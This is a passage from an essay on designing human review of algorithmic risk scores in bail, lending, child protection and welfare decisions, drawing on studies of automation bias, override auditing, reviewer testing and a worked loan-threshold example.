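An output can also give the arguments for and against each choice. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this with 450 people who reported illegal posts in a mock social-media feed and picked the German law each post broke. Some saw one suggested law with a reason, and others saw pros and cons for several. Each person with AI help got one correct output and one with a deliberate error. When the AI was wrong, people who saw pros and cons chose the right law more often, and their mistakes were legally closer to the right answer. When the AI was right, people who saw the single suggestion decided faster. A bail screen could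 list the facts that favour release and those that favour detention, but a judge with five minutes per case may not read both lists.

### Show who set the threshold

If an agency gives advice, it can show where the advice comes from. A bail screen might replace "Detain" with "The county's bail committee recommends detention above 20%, because it counts one harmful release as equal to four needless detentions. This forecast is 24%." A judge could then accept the 24% forecast but disagree with the committee's four-to-one weighting.

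This would not always reduce deference. Dane County's commissioner gave the recommendation less weight because he doubted the local debate behind it. Kentucky's judges may have given theirs more weight because it came from the legislature. Both reactions seem reasonable, since a statute should count for more than a committee's first attempt. But an employer's name may discourage dissent too much. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair.

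Disclosure is also politically difficult, because a county that publishes the ratio of four to one will have to defend it to victims' groups and defence lawyers, who will want different numbers. But the tool uses that ratio whether or not anyone publishes it.

### Record the human's view first

Organizations can require reviewers to form a view before they see the tool's output, as the credit committees did when they expected a score later. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with people who judged defendants in invented cases. Wrong AI support did more damage when participants saw it before making their own judgments than when they saw it afterwards.

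But people often give up a correct first answer. Chen and colleagues' participants answered each question alone before seeing the AI's suggestion. In 203 instances the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 94 of those (46%) the participant switched to a wrong answer. Participants also rejected good advice. Their overall accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%, although copying the AI every time would have given 78%.

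*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) found the same two problems among doctors, who made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and could then change their own. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when they trusted it highly and 8% when they trusted it less. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Giving reasons against the AI's answer when trust was high, and reasons for it when trust was low, reduced these mistakes by up to 38%. Forced pauses made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but no more likely to accept right ones. A court would struggle to copy this method because participants reported their trust after every case, having just learned the right answer, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate trust accurately enough from behaviour alone. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, interrupting people with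 questions that prompted them to reflect did not measurably improve accuracy.

The best reason to record an officer's first view may be that it creates evidence. If she writes "approve", sees the score and changes to "refuse", the bank knows that something about the screen changed her mind. This takes extra time on every case. Managers also have to avoid using the record to rank staff, because freelancers in Almog's study ignored good advice when an evaluator could see how often they switched to it.

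### Withhold uncertain output

In theory, a tool should withhold advice near the threshold, where the reviewer's own information is most likely to decide the case. Cohen and colleagues' puzzle study offers some indirect support for dividing decisions according to the AI's confidence. They calculated afterwards that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had been used whenever it was clearly more confident in one option than in the next, and the person's answer had been used otherwise. The same people making every decision were 60.5% accurate. But they had seen the AI's probabilities on every puzzle, so nobody has shown that hiding them would help.

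A designer also has to decide what "uncertain" means. A forecast of 20% based on thousands of similar cases is precise, but it gives little guidance if the threshold is also 20%, so the tool could show the forecast without a recommendation. A forecast of 60% for a type of applicant rare in the model's training data may be badly wrong, even though it is far from the threshold. The tool should probably withhold both the forecast and the recommendation then, and show the reviewer the reason.

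The EDPS argues that a tool should pass some cases to a person, for example when a welfare tool finds that income records conflict with what a claimant declared. It also warns that many systems can't detect the cases they are unable to assess reliably. Even if they can, the reviewer gets the hardest cases with no output to help, so an agency that withholds output on a third of its files needs to allow reviewers more time for those files.

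### Voluntary and shared consultation

An agency can let staff decide whether to open the score. Those who don't open it haven't contradicted it, so they have less to fear if a case goes badly. Colorado's teams were free to ignore the score, but they recorded it in most cases.

Voluntary use works best if people know when they need help, but they may not. In Cohen and colleagues' first puzzle study, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds that someone would switch to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Sticking with an answer out of confidence is sensible only if confident people are usually right. An optional tool may also go almost entirely unused, as with the Pennsylvania judges who ignored their sentencing tool. The agency should at least log when staff open the tool.

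Having two people decide is another safeguard. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 40% of a tool's errors. If they work independently, only 16% of the errors will get past both. If the second sees the first one's approval and accepts it, the pair will still miss 40%. The EDPS guide describes both versions, and independent review seems better for catching errors, though it takes twice the staff. Even two independent reviewers will tend to miss the same errors if they read the same misleading file.

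Sharing the work can also leave nobody responsible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a template for an organisation to record who monitors a system, what they can see and when they may step in. Trying the template on a hiring system with two official overseers revealed a risk that each would leave problems to the other. The teams of about five in the Colorado trial seem to have avoided this, perhaps because they discussed each case aloud, but the trial did not compare teams with individuals.

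### Review agreements as well as overrides

These changes won't help much if staff take a risk only when they disagree with the output. Many agencies require a reason or a supervisor's approval only for overrides, which makes agreement the safe choice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of help. The EDPS reports that advisers could override it but had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In US immigration detention, Hausman found that supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

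Reviewing only overrides also misses most errors. Suppose staff agree with a tool in 900 of 1,000 cases and override it in 100. If 5% of the agreements and 20% of the overrides are wrong, there are 45 bad agreements and 20 bad overrides. A supervisor who reads every override will find the 20 and conclude that staff should override less. If she instead reads 50 random agreements and 50 random overrides, she should find two or three bad agreements and about ten bad overrides. Applying those error rates to all 1,000 cases would show her that most mistakes are agreements. An external audit of Spain's VioGén system, which scores the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed it 95% of the time, so a review of overrides alone would cover one case in 20.

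The supervisor should decide each sampled case before she sees the tool's output or the first decision, because otherwise she may defer to them too. She should also look for patterns in who benefits from overrides. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals overrode even the fair model partly to suit their own preferences, and the experts they consulted wanted organisations to check overrides for bias.

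The EDPS points out that sampling has limits. It usually finds a mistake after the harm has happened, and it does nothing for people whose files aren't sampled, so they still need a way to appeal.

### Test reviewers with known errors

Software used in X-ray security screening inserts fictional threats, such as weapons, into the images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends this kind of test for people who oversee automated decisions, because people stop looking carefully when errors are rare.

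A child-protection agency could do the same with closed files. It might copy 40 old referrals, add another family's record to each, recalculate the scores and mix the copies with 40 unaltered referrals. If screeners notice 12 of the 40 errors, their detection rate is 30%, with an uncertainty range of about 18% to 45%. Without the unaltered referrals, a screener who distrusted every file would seem to perform perfectly. Allegheny County's faulty database queries amounted to an accidental test of this kind on real families, but a planned test should never affect a live case.

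These audits measure whether people catch errors that the auditor thought of, such as a wrong record or a miscalculated score. They can't easily test whether someone recognises a bad forecast, since no single outcome proves a forecast wrong. Fairness is even harder to test. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that EU discrimination law has relied on context and judges' intuition more than on statistics, so there is often no agreed right answer that would show a tool had misled the overseer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes a similar limit in much of the research on reliance, which scores people against a known truth.

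### Measure whether the human helps

An agency that wants to know whether its reviewers improve outcomes has to look at the cases where they disagree with the tool. A bank can do this fairly cheaply. Suppose it breaks even on a type of loan when 13% of borrowers default. If officers approve 200 applicants whom the tool would have refused, those loans make the bank money if only 9% default and lose it money if 20% do. The bank could also lend to a random 50 of the applicants whom the tool would approve but officers would refuse, and see how many default. A court can't jail people at random to learn about its judges, so it has to rely on less direct methods, such as withholding the score in some cases.

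The agency also needs a baseline for measuring deference. *From Text to Trust* (2025), an experiment on predicting income and reoffending, counted how often people who never saw the AI's wrong recommendations gave the same wrong answers. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) tested whether college advisers use information that the algorithm doesn't have.

Someone other than the reviewer should do this analysis. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three groups: people who oversee single outputs as they appear, people who look for patterns over time, and people who enforce legal duties. A bail judge who sees one defendant at a time can't tell that a tool overestimates risk for people over 50, but an analyst with two years of records can. The analyst should also report back to the judge. The bank and hiring staff in Gaudeul and colleagues' study complained that they never found out whether their decisions,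 or the AI's, had turned out well.

### The case for strong defaults

So far the aim has been to protect the reviewer's judgement, but sometimes a legislature wants to change that judgement. Kentucky's lawmakers recommended release without money bail because they thought judges demanded money too often. If judges had treated the recommendation as one more piece of information, the law would have failed.

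Free discretion can also lead to worse decisions, as it did for most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study, and to unequal ones. In an earlier paper on Kentucky, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges overrode the recommendation of leniency more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Advice can make decisions more consistent, as Dane County's printout did.

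These are good reasons for a strong default if the threshold reflects a legitimate public choice, the forecast is accurate for the people it covers and officials have little useful information of their own. They are much weaker where officials have important information that the tool lacks, as in child protection, where the score usually leaves out the new allegation. A default also has to allow exceptions in unusual cases, which Louisiana's parole law does not.

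If lawmakers want a default to bind, they should write it as a presumption, put the threshold in the law and list the grounds for departing from it. Officials would then know they are applying a policy, and voters would know whom to hold responsible for it. An agency that colours a score red to get the same effect makes that policy choice without disclosing it. Albright's result is a reason to monitor overrides by race even under a well-designed default, because officials may use the exceptions more for some people than for others.

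### One loan on two screens

Suppose an applicant asks a bank for $10,000 over two years. The bank could show its loan officer either of these screens.

| | Forecast | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Main message | About 15 in 100 similar borrowers fell 90 days behind within two years | Refuse this loan |
| Basis | 4,000 past borrowers with similar records who received loans of about this size on these terms | The forecast is 15% and the bank's limit is 13% |
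| Source of the limit | None shown | The credit committee set it in March, assuming a gain of $900 from a repaid loan and a loss of $6,000 from a default |
| Left out | Anything the applicant has told the branch | Anything the applicant has told the branch, and the harm to her of a refusal |

The 13% limit comes from the threshold formula, 900/(900 + 6,000). At a risk of 15%, the bank would expect to gain $765 and lose $900, for an average loss of $135 per loan.

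With the forecast screen, the officer has three things to check:

- Data: do all the records belong to this applicant, and are they up to date?
- Target: is falling 90 days behind the event that matters here, and would a smaller loan or a longer term change the risk?
- Case facts: does she differ from the 4,000 borrowers in some way that the model missed, such as a signed contract for a better job?

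With the recommendation screen, the officer needs to check all of these and three more:

- Costs: are $900 and $6,000 still realistic for this kind of loan?
- Threshold: does the 13% limit follow from those costs, and did the committee mean it to apply to this product?
- Legal standard: may the bank refuse her on this basis, and can it give her the explanation that the law requires?

A mistake in the forecast needs a different correction from a mistake in the limit. If one of the late payments belongs to someone else, and removing it lowers the forecast to 11%, the recommendation changes to "approve" because the bank now has a better estimate of her risk. If the bank has become better at recovering bad debts and now loses only $4,500 on a default, the limit rises to 900/5,400, or about 17%. The recommendation also changes to "approve", but her forecast is still 15%. An officer who checked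 only the applicant's records would not find the outdated loss figure.

Few loan officers could make all six checks on every file. Züger and colleagues (2025), who studied human-in-the-loop roles in consumer lending, note that designers rarely base such roles on evidence about real working conditions. An officer with a few minutes per application and no authority over the limit can't do much about an outdated loss figure, even if she suspects one. The bank could have its credit committee and lawyers review the costs, threshold and legal standard every quarter, and give officers a way to report a limit that looks wrong. The officer could then spend her time on the applicant's records and statements.
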